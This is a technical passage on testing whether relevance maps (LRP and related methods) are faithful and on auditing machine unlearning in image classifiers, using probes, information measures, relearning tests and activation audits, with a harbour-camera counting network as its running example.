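Asking two questions about the same scene is a demanding test of whether a method's maps reflect how the network uses the image, because the two questions can require different ones. Arras and colleagues contrast this with ordinary classification, where the network detects every important feature and separates the classes only in its last layer, so they are not surprised that maps for different classes look alike. However, shared features alone don't explain how similar the z-plus maps were.

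The mask marks the region that contains the information for a correct answer, but the network may have used other regions. The plain background makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a network could learn to guess from the other objects. The mask is even less reliable as a guide to what an unlearned network uses, because that network may no longer be supposed to give the correct answer.

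### Deleted pixels make strange images

Blacking out a square in a photograph makes it unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may fall because the image looks strange and not because evidence is missing. This probably happened in tests by Anani and colleagues. At the last convolutional layer, maps from plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation formed a grid-like pattern that located the right photograph no better than chance. Deleting the highlighted pixels still caused a steep drop in confidence, which the researchers attribute to the pattern of holes.

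Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They used a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and tested seven attribution methods, not including LRP, on 116 scans. They replaced patches with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity, and also tried attention masking, which removes the patches from the transformer's computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random deletion order and three of the methods.

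| Order of deletion | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map beats a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best maps beat a random order by 0.176. The black patches seem to disrupt the network so badly that their position hardly matters. An area of 0.355 is close to one third, the average confidence expected from a network that can no longer distinguish the three classes.

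Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on what replaces the removed parts of the image. The evidence is weaker at the top of the table, where Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM swap ranks but have overlapping confidence intervals. The classifier was also right only 57% of the time. The replacement has a much larger effect on the random baseline. This matters for LRP too, because a test with black patches could make a good map look useless.

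### Criteria that prefer different maps

Even with a perfect replacement, evaluators must still decide what a faithful map should predict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight criteria and shows that three well-known ones can each rank a different explanation of the same output highest.

In one example, a model with four features gives a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's attribution and the drop from removing it. Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost when only the two top-ranked features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures the loss when those two are removed.

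| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features contribute almost nothing without the others. The third identifies the pair whose removal does the most damage, although each of those features matters little on its own. All three results are correct measurements of the same model and differ because the features interact.

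Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement because it demands accuracy without specifying what the explanation claims. The intended use has to specify that. At the harbour, the claim comes largely from the regulator's order that the count must not depend on people, so the relevant comparison is between a frame with a person and the same frame without one. Like comprehensiveness, this comparison tests dependence, but the regulator's order, rather than the relevance map, determines which region to remove. Their framework covers one fixed model, so a before-and-after check has to apply the same comparison to both models.

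### Relevance on a feature unrelated to the label

Some features help a model even though they carry no information about the label on their own. Suppose the label z is 1 or −1, and η is a disturbance unrelated to it. One feature is their sum, x₁ = z + η, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = η. x₂ by itself doesn't help predict the label, but subtracting it from x₁ removes the disturbance, so the model f = x₁ − x₂ = z is always right. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

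LRP's basic rule gives each feature its contribution to the sum, x₁ and −x₂. For examples with the label z = 1, the relevance is:

| Disturbance η | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, half the relevance goes to a feature unrelated to the label. The z-plus rule gives the same result there because both contributions are positive.

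Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general version of this example, in which the features share only part of their noise. They found that gradients, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations assign importance to the suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) says the same of LRP, because its scores in a linear model are based on the weights. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in experiments that many popular methods do poorly on such data. The derivations cover linear models, so how often the problem occurs in deep networks is an open question.

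Pixel flipping doesn't expose the problem. In the example above, removing x₂ leaves f = z + η and raises the mean squared error from zero to the variance of η, so a deletion test would confirm that x₂ is important.

The model uses x₂, since raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. But both the map and the deletion test are wrong under Wilming and colleagues' definition, which counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. PatternAttribution gives the suppressor no relevance in the linear case, but it was much worse than LRP at finding the neurons that Chang and colleagues' digit classifier depended on. The two methods measure different things, and for unlearning the relevant one is usually what the model uses.

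Suppressors still complicate the before-and-after check. A rider's body heat may blur into the pixels of the bicycle, and a retrained harbour network could use the rider's torso to estimate that heat and subtract it. The torso would then receive relevance even though the network had never learned to count people.

The result then depends on how one removes the person. With z = 1 and η = 3, setting x₂ alone to zero changes the output from 1 to 4. Removing the disturbance from the scene changes both features, to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the output stays at 1. Painting over the torso is like the first case, while showing the network the same scene without the rider is like the second, which is the one the regulator cares about.

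### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods can do no better than guessing at certain questions about a model. The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if, for every model and baseline, its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline inputs.
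- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose someone wants to use a feature's score to decide whether the output is flat or rising when that feature changes slightly. For any decision rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method,

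specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If the rule is guaranteed to recognise rising models with probability 0.9, its guaranteed probability of recognising flat ones is at most 0.1. A rule that ignores the scores and answers "rising" 90% of the time has guarantees that are just as good.

Two models with one feature show why. Suppose the input is x = 3 and the baseline is 0. The first model computes x/3. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, then stays flat. Both outputs rise by 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But near x = 3, only the first model's output changes with x. The general proof requires a baseline that extends beyond the small interval in question and a class of models rich enough to contain such pairs, such as ordinary ReLU networks.

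LRP doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. In a ReLU network, the basic rule equals gradient times input, which is linear but not complete. For example, ReLU(x − 1) is 2 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 0, so a complete method would give 2, but gradient times input gives 3. Without bias terms, the scores add up to f(x) − f(0), which makes them complete only for a baseline of zero. Such networks are also too limited for the theorem, because doubling the input always doubles their output. Sarpong and Commey treat LRP as complete because it conserves relevance from layer to layer. But conservation makes the scores add up to f(x), which equals f(x) − f(x′) only when the output for the baseline x′ is zero.

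The gamma, z-plus and alpha-beta rules also fail the linearity condition. A linear method must score each term by its own function, but these rules gave different maps for two networks that both compute 2a + b.

The theorem therefore proves nothing about LRP, but this doesn't make LRP reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues show that plain gradients can distinguish a flat output from a rising one if the change to the input is small enough, and the basic LRP rule can do the same for any nonzero input. But removing a person is a large change, and the basic rule can miss its effect. Suppose a network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a), where a is the strength of a person's heat signature. At a = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so the basic rule gives the person no relevance, even though painting the person out would reduce a to 0 and lower the output to 0.

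Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at identifying whether the output was sensitive to a feature and in which direction the output moved. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method performed at about chance. The image tests changed single pixels, so they don't show how well a map identifies a whole object.

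They advise defining the question and querying the model directly. For the harbour this takes only two queries, one on the original frame and one on the same frame with the person erased. If the erased frame is the baseline, a complete attribution method's scores for the person's pixels must add up to the difference between the two outputs, so one can compute that total without using an attribution method.

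### Removing the object before and after unlearning

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested whether two models with different explanations also respond differently to the features those explanations highlight. They used SHAP and LIME on house-price and wine-quality data, training 85 models on each dataset and keeping those with an error within 15% of the best. When the explanations of two models named different top features, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature. On house prices, this expectation failed for 76% of such pairs with SHAP and 72% with LIME. On wine quality, it failed for 66% with SHAP.

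These rates are close to what random attributions would produce, although the models disagreed about the top feature in at most 12% of comparisons. Low scores were also unreliable, since between 26% and 33% of the features with almost no attribution still noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation. The results don't cover LRP or images, but a before-and-after check also relies on inferring a difference in behaviour from a difference in maps.

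The regions LRP highlights are not always the ones the model uses. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, found that further training can change a model's LRP maps while its accuracy and what it relies on stay nearly the same.

The matching test for unlearning is to remove the forgotten object and measure the effect in both models. This test is a proposal based on the evidence above and does not come from an unlearning study. Dreyer and colleagues came close to it when they measured both accuracy on stamped photographs and the timestamp's relevance.

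For each frame x that contains a person, prepare a frame x⁻ that shows the same scene without the person. The harbour camera is fixed, so a patch from a frame taken shortly before or after can usually fill the gap, which avoids black squares. The patch should also cover the person's shadow, reflection or surrounding warmth. Then compute two numbers for each network:

- the removal effect, E = f(x) − f(x⁻);
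- the person's relevance P, which is the signed total of the LRP scores inside the person's outline in x.

The test compares the change in P with the change in E. Applied to three edits of the small network y = 2a + b, where a is the person and b the bicycle, it gives:

| Edit and LRP rule | Person's relevance P | Removal effect E |
|---|---|---|
| Person's output weight cut to 0.2, basic rule | 2 → 0.4 | 2 → 0.4 |
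| Bias term of −4 added and spread over the hidden units | 2 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Person detected and then subtracted, z-plus at the output | 2 → 0.67 | 2 → 0 |

The change in relevance matches the change in the removal effect only in the first row. When the two disagree, E is the better evidence about whether the output depends on the person. Constants added to the output also don't affect E, because they cancel out in the subtraction.

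The test needs controls. Removing a bicycle should still lower the count by about one. Replacing an equally large patch of empty water should change almost nothing, and any effect shows how much the editing itself disturbs the network. The baseline for the effect of removing people should be the range of that effect across several retrained networks, not zero, because a bicycle may be harder to recognise without its rider.

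Removing an object can also fail to show that the network depends on it when another object supplies the same evidence. Suppose a network outputs y = max(a, b), where a is 1 if a person is present, b is 1 if a bicycle is present, and each is 0 otherwise. Removing the person from a frame that also contains a bicycle leaves the output at 1, but removing the person from a frame without a bicycle lowers it to 0. The test set should therefore include frames that contain people but no bicycles.

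To test the unlearning of the class "trout", one can cut the trout out of a photograph, fill in the background and compare the "trout" logit for the two versions. If unlearning only added a large negative constant to that logit, removing the trout would change it by the same amount as before unlearning. One should also compare the differences between logits, since these decide the predicted class.

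Filling in the background is harder behind a trout than at the harbour, and a poor fill brings back the problem of strange images. An auditor could first run the test on a few hundred photographs where the fill works well. If changes in relevance follow changes in the removal effect there, the auditor has some reason to trust the maps for similar photographs where the object can't be removed cleanly.

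## What the model still stores when its outputs and maps look clean

The network may still recognise people even if erasing them from the harbour frames no longer changes the count and the relevance map assigns them no relevance. Its last hidden layer could contain a neuron that equals 1 whenever a person is in the frame but has a weight of zero to the count. Any rule that distributes relevance in proportion to weighted contributions gives this neuron a share of x_j · 0 = 0, so no map of the count made with such a rule can reveal it. Anyone who reads the neuron's activation directly can still tell whether a person is in the frame.

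Yong and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take a retrained classifier with features h(x) and final-layer weights W, and a nonzero vector z₀ for which W z₀ = 0. Now build a second network that adds z₀ to the features of every forgotten image and leaves all other images alone. Its outputs are identical, because

W(h(x) + z₀) = W h(x),

but a linear probe can detect the added z₀. Such a vector always exists when a network has more features than classes, as most classifiers do. Matching a retrained model's outputs perfectly therefore does not rule out stored content.

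Researchers look for what the model still stores by training probes on its activations, estimating how much information the activations hold about the forget set, or measuring how quickly the model relearns the forgotten class.

### Reading the class from the activations

Yong and colleagues froze each edited network and trained a new final layer on all of CIFAR-10, including the forgotten class, using the original labels. If the new layer recognises the forgotten class, the frozen layers still separate it from the others.

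| Network | Own output, forgotten class | Probe, forgotten class | Probe, retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.20% | 98.11% |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 45.14% | 98.26% |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 46.02% | 98.08% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.55% | 49.38% | 85.19% |
| UNSIR | 0.00% | 54.18% | 23.91% |
| SSD | 0.00% | 70.24% | 97.37% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.24% | 96.50% |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 74.68% | 97.45% |
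| POUR-P | 0.00% | 83.38% | 98.10% |

A probe could identify the forgotten class far more easily after four of the methods than after retraining, although the models' outputs showed almost no trace of it. The class was easiest to identify after POUR-P, which changes only the features that feed the final layer and leaves all earlier layers unchanged. UNSIR's lower figure doesn't show successful unlearning, because the same probe could hardly identify the retained classes either.

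SCRUB nearly matches retraining here, but when Yong and colleagues compared the geometry of the activations, SCRUB's network was further from the retrained networks than the original network was. These results are compatible because a network can arrange its activations unlike any retrained network without holding more information about the forgotten class. Part of SCRUB's mismatch concerns the retained classes. Yong and colleagues compared the directions in which unlearning and retraining moved the average activation. The cosine similarity was 0.925 for forgotten images but −0.280 for retained images, where another retrained network scored 0.543.

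A probe's accuracy means little without a result from the same probe on a retrained network. The probe reached 45.14% on a network that had never trained on the class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. An auditor should therefore compare Amnesiac's 74.68% with 45.14% instead of 10%.

Gao and colleagues used a linear probe and a second method that doesn't require training a new layer. The second method averages the features of each class and assigns every image to the class with the nearest average. In their original CIFAR-10 networks, both methods and the network's own output agreed to within 0.04 percentage points on the class they later removed. A large gap between output and probe after unlearning therefore comes from the edit.

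Choosing more carefully which weights to edit may not make an unlearned class harder to recover. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compared three ways of unlearning a class: updating only the weights selected by a saliency score, updating the same number of randomly selected weights, and updating without restriction. All three left the class substantially easier to recover than retraining did, and their probe accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The saliency score ranks weights and is unrelated to attribution maps of the input, but the result still raises a doubt about Chang and colleagues' method, which selects neurons by LRP, because they did not probe the edited networks.

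### Estimating how much information remains

A linear probe on the final features misses information that is stored in earlier layers or encoded nonlinearly. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures information at several depths of the network. Let Y be 1 if an image belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise, and let Z_ℓ be the activations after layer ℓ. The mutual information I(Z_ℓ; Y) is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about Y.

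To estimate it, they freeze the network up to layer ℓ, give the later layers new random weights, and train those layers to tell the two groups of images apart. The training objective, InfoNCE, gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The procedure amounts to a nonlinear probe at each depth. The information difference index (IDI) then compares the edited network (u) with the original (o) and a retrained one (r):

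IDI = Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ^u; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^r; Y)] / Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ^o; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^r; Y)].

An index of 0 means the edited network holds as much information about the forget set as a retrained one, and 1 means it holds as much as the original. Suppose the original network has 0.40 and 0.38 bits at two depths, the retrained one 0.36 and 0.24, and the edited one 0.39 and 0.33. The index is (0.03 + 0.09) / (0.04 + 0.14) ≈ 0.67, so about two-thirds of the original's excess over the retrained network remains.

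In the 2024 version of their paper, Jeon and colleagues removed one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and five classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A later version appeared at AAAI 2026.

| Method | IDI, CIFAR-10 | IDI, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 1.014 | 1.152 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| COLA | 0.010 | 0.040 |
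| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |

On CIFAR-10, all six methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.1% or less, but Bad Teacher, which trains the network to imitate an incompetent one on the forget set, removed none of the excess information. The ranking also changes between datasets. SCRUB matches retraining on CIFAR-10 but leaves about half the excess on ImageNet, while fine-tuning's score improves from 0.671 on CIFAR-10 to 0.102 on ImageNet. A good score on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence about a larger one. COLA is Jeon and colleagues' own method and directly reshapes the features that the index measures, so its low scores need confirmation from a different test.

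One test on CIFAR-10 replaced each network's final layer with a random one and trained only that layer on 2% of the data. The network retrained from scratch without the forgotten class reached at most 41% accuracy on that class, and COLA scored similarly low, whereas Bad Teacher, SalUn and random labels all exceeded 82%.

Another of their experiments shows that a network can do well on output tests when only its final layer has changed. They froze the other layers and trained the final one to copy the original network's outputs with the forgotten class ruled out, which took 6.2 seconds. The resulting network beat five published methods on a membership inference test and came second in matching the retrained network's output probabilities. Its index is necessarily 1, because the index is computed from layers that did not change.

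A surplus at one depth can cancel a deficit at another in the index, so a score of 0 doesn't prove that the layers match. The index also requires a retrained network for comparison. Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned network when no retrained one is available, but a score of 0 then means only that the two unlearned networks hold equal amounts.

### Relearning as a measurement

If a network still represents a class, it should relearn that class with less training than a network that never learned it would need. Yong and colleagues trained their edited networks further on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until accuracy on new images of that class reached 90%.

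| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on retained classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 35.89–57.71% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79.07–82.63% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 76.79–78.01% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned the class sooner than retrained networks and stayed more accurate on the other classes, which agrees with the probe results. SCRUB relearned it fastest, but its 0% accuracy on the other classes suggests that it had started to label almost every image as the forgotten class, so its speed alone doesn't show that it had stored the most content.

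Amnesiac is harder to explain because a probe could read the class with 74.68% accuracy, yet the network never relearned it within the time allowed. The probe trained on thousands of labelled examples and only had to fit one layer, so it may have found information that retraining on five images could not bring back. The network's failure to relearn the class quickly therefore doesn't show that the information is gone.

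Probes and relearning tests that train on real images of the forgotten class may teach the network that class instead of uncovering what it still stores. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) avoid this problem by training without images. They generate random feature vectors and classify them with the edited network's final layer. Vectors classified confidently keep their labels, and those near a boundary between classes are relabelled as the forgotten class. They then train only the final layer on these vectors, leaving the earlier layers frozen. If the network then recognises real images of the forgotten class, the frozen features must already have separated those images from the others.

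Their Relearning Score rewards recovery of the forgotten class only if the retained classes survive. Let R_f be the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class and R_r be 1 minus any loss on the retained classes. The score is the harmonic mean,

RS = 2 R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f).

If accuracy on the forgotten class rises from 0% to 60% while accuracy on the other classes falls by 4 points, the score is 2 · 0.96 · 0.60 / 1.56 ≈ 0.74. SCRUB's collapse in the previous test would give a score close to zero.

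Dehghani and colleagues tested ten unlearning methods, removing each CIFAR-10 class in turn. Bad Teacher had the highest single-class score, 0.98, followed by DELETE with 0.97. But retrained networks, which had never seen the removed class, reached 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 on CIFAR-100. This may be because unfamiliar images tend to fall in regions where a classifier is uncertain, so relabelling those regions captures part of any new class. Running the test with images from an unrelated dataset would show how much of the score comes from this effect.

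Dehghani and colleagues subtract a retrained network's score for the same class from the unlearned network's score. They say a high score is not evidence of leftover content if the difference is near zero. The largest differences on CIFAR-10 were +0.77 for Bad Teacher and +0.75 for DELETE, compared with +0.12 for SCRUB. SalUn's largest difference was +0.55 on CIFAR-10 and +0.08 on CIFAR-100.

The IDI and the image-free test can be compared for five methods, because both studies used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

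| Network | IDI, Jeon and colleagues | Average accuracy after relearning, Dehghani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 32.72% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.014 | 96.24% |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 80.92% |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 71.57% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 31.98% |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 33.18% |

The two measurements agree on every method except fine-tuning, which keeps two-thirds of the excess information according to the IDI but looks like retraining in the relearning test. Fine-tuning may have removed information from the last features but left it in earlier layers, which the IDI includes and the relearning test does not. The networks also came from different laboratories, so differences in training could explain the disagreement. The result also depends on which relearning test is used. On Tiny-ImageNet, fine-tuning exceeded the retrained network by at most 0.14 in the image-free test,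 but by up to 0.93 in an older test that uses five real images of the class.

Such disagreements let a developer report whichever result is more flattering. Xue and colleagues warn in their survey that providers may report selectively to hide incomplete removal. An auditor should therefore choose the tests and the retrained networks for comparison before seeing any results.

### Forgetting through the bias term

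The quickest way to suppress a class leaves all the stored information in place. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* subtracted 15 from the bias term of one CIFAR-10 class in a ResNet-18, which took 0.018 seconds. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.20% to 0.00%, and accuracy on the rest rose from 95.53% to 96.14% because the network could no longer misclassify other images as that class.

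The paper argues that ordinary unlearning methods rely on the same shortcut, and derives a reason why they might. In standard training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the bias term of class k is

∂L/∂b_k = p_k − 1 if k is the correct class, and p_k otherwise,

where p_k is the probability the network gives to class k. A class that is missing from the training data is never correct, so its gradient is always positive and every step of gradient descent lowers its bias term. This also happens when a network retrains from scratch on the retained data, so a lowered bias term is not in itself a sign of failed unlearning.

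The paper's measurements do not support the stronger claim that methods forget mainly in this way. It reports a stability score equal to 1/(1 + gap), where the gap is the distance between the average bias terms of the forgotten and retained classes. Converting the scores for one CIFAR-10 class back into gaps gives:

| Network | Gap between bias terms |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 |
| Random labels | 0.05 |
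| SalUn | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.07 |
| Retrained | 0.16 |
| SCRUB | 0.64 |
| 15 subtracted by hand | 15.0 |

Lowering a class's logit by 0.64 roughly halves its odds against any other class, which is far too little to reduce accuracy from 93% to zero. Lowering it by 15 divides the odds by about three million. SCRUB and the other methods must therefore suppress the class mostly by changing weights. SCRUB's bias for the forgotten class is still about 0.62 below the lowest bias among the retained classes, so it can be used to identify the forgotten class even though it isn't the main cause of the forgetting.

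The deliberate subtraction leaves all activations and weights unchanged, so LRP's basic rule, with a separate share for the bias term, produces the same map of the forgotten class's logit as before. An auditor would correctly conclude that the evidence for the class is intact, which the accuracy of 0.00% hides. Other treatments of the bias term can reverse the map's signs or shift its scores, as with the bias term of −4 in the small network. Starting from the class's probability instead of its logit is also risky. The probability is now almost zero, so the raw map is almost blank and looks like successful forgetting.

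The map is less reliable as a check when someone retrains only the final layer, as Jeon and colleagues did in 6.2 seconds. Retraining changes the weights from the features to the forgotten class, so the relevance on the object may fall sharply or turn negative. That would reflect a real change in how the output uses the features, but the features are identical to the original network's and still contain all the same information.

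### Maps and stored information on the same networks

These predictions about maps follow from LRP's formulas, but nobody seems to have tested them. A search found no study that both drew attribution maps and measured residual information on the same unlearned networks. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* has the networks such a study needs (an original, an unlearned and a retrained one), but it compares their Grad-CAM maps on only three images, without a probe or relearning test. Yong and colleagues, Jeon and colleagues, and Dehghani and colleagues measured stored information but didn't draw attribution maps. It is therefore unknown how well a changed map predicts the amount of stored content in practice.

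Yong and colleagues compared networks at four depths. At the first three, even the original network's activations for forgotten images had a similarity of about 0.9 to those of a retrained network. Clear differences appeared only at the last depth, just before the classifier. Retraining therefore seems to change mostly the late layers, so the maps would have to be sensitive to those layers, but a z-plus map of a deep network hardly depends on them.

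A useful experiment could start with methods these studies have already measured. For each edited network, one would record how far the relevance on the object has fallen, using the logit of the forgotten class and the basic rule, and then compute the IDI. Bad Teacher, SalUn and SCRUB cover the range from full to no excess information on CIFAR-10. The bias subtraction and the retrained final layer would serve as controls, since both leave the IDI at 1 but should produce different maps. If the fall in relevance tracked the IDI for the other methods, a map could at least serve as a first screen for them that takes little compute.

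### Auditing the change inside the network

An outside auditor faces a further difficulty, because the company that claims to have unlearned something also controls the outputs. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, propose to audit the activations instead. The auditor runs the original and the submitted network on the forget set and on an equally large control set of retained images, then makes four measurements for each image:

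- how much the set of active neurons has changed;
- how far the activations have turned, measured by cosine distance;
- how many of the image's nearest neighbours among a set of reference images have changed;
- how much less closely the image now fits with reference images of its own class.

The auditor uses the control set to distinguish a change aimed at the forget set from a drift of the whole network. For each measurement, the auditor computes a gap by subtracting the average for the control images from the average for the forgotten ones. To see what gaps chance can produce, the auditor shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "control" many times and recomputes everything. The auditor then divides each real gap by its chance variation and takes the second largest of the four results as the audit score, so at least two measurements must show the change. The network passes if its score exceeds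 a threshold set from the shuffled scores. With 999 shuffles and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest shuffled score.

Across three image datasets and six unlearning procedures, including retraining, the audit passed 98.9% of class removals and 94.9% of removals of individual examples. It rejected more than 99% of submissions in which only the outputs had changed. It also rejected 96.8% of networks trained further on the class with its correct labels, so not every change aimed at the forget set passes. Without the control set, overall accuracy on class requests dropped from 99.1% to 84.2%.

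Zhou and colleagues claim that a pass shows a change inside the network that concerns the requested data and is larger than ordinary drift. The shuffling supports this claim statistically, because if an update affected both groups of images alike, the network should pass only about as often as the chosen tolerance allows. The claim assumes that the auditor receives the submitted network's true activations.

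Passing the audit does not show that a network has lost the information. The audit's tests counted acceptance as correct for any network that had gone through one of the six unlearning procedures, regardless of what the procedure had left behind. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the audit accepted 99.0% of the classes that SalUn had unlearned, while Jeon and colleagues found that SalUn kept about 94% of the excess information on the same dataset and network design. The audit accepted Amnesiac 98.6% of the time, although Yong and colleagues could still read the forgotten class well with a probe. The audit measures only how far a network is from the original, and a network can end up far from the original without getting closer to a retrained one.

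The audit can also pass incomplete unlearning. When Zhou and colleagues removed only 75% of the requested images of a class, the audit accepted the result 84.2% of the time, compared with 6.8% when they removed 25%. Passing the audit is therefore good evidence that a company has changed something inside the network, but much weaker evidence that it has completed the removal.

### When disuse is enough

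Whether stored content matters depends on the purpose of the unlearning. Yong and colleagues present their comparison with retrained activations as a diagnostic tool and "not as a universal axiom". It would often be the wrong test for artefact unlearning. If a hospital wants its classifier to ignore a scanner's watermark, the diagnoses need to stay the same with and without the watermark, but some neurons can still respond to it.

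In Dreyer and colleagues' timestamp experiments, RR-ClArC raised accuracy on stamped photographs by 19 percentage points without changing the layers that detect the timestamp, so a probe on those layers would find the timestamp as easily as in the original network. If we counted the readable timestamp as a failure, we would reject an edit that did almost everything its users wanted. Requiring erasure could also do harm, since by suppressing a whole direction, P-ClArC damaged features that the skin-lesion networks needed.

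Leaving an unused timestamp detector in the network is less secure if the network will be trained again. Fine-tuning on photographs in which timestamps coincide with a class could bring the detector back into use. Comparing predictions with and without the timestamp after each round of training would catch this without erasing the detector.

The argument fails for privacy requests and for networks whose weights are public. Jeon and colleagues point to open models such as Stable Diffusion and LLaMA, which many people download and fine-tune. Anyone who has the weights can add a new final layer, so a promise about the old outputs gives no protection. If the harbour network's owner publishes the weights and has promised to remove what the network learned from images of people, the auditor needs to run probes and relearning tests and compare the results with those from retrained networks.
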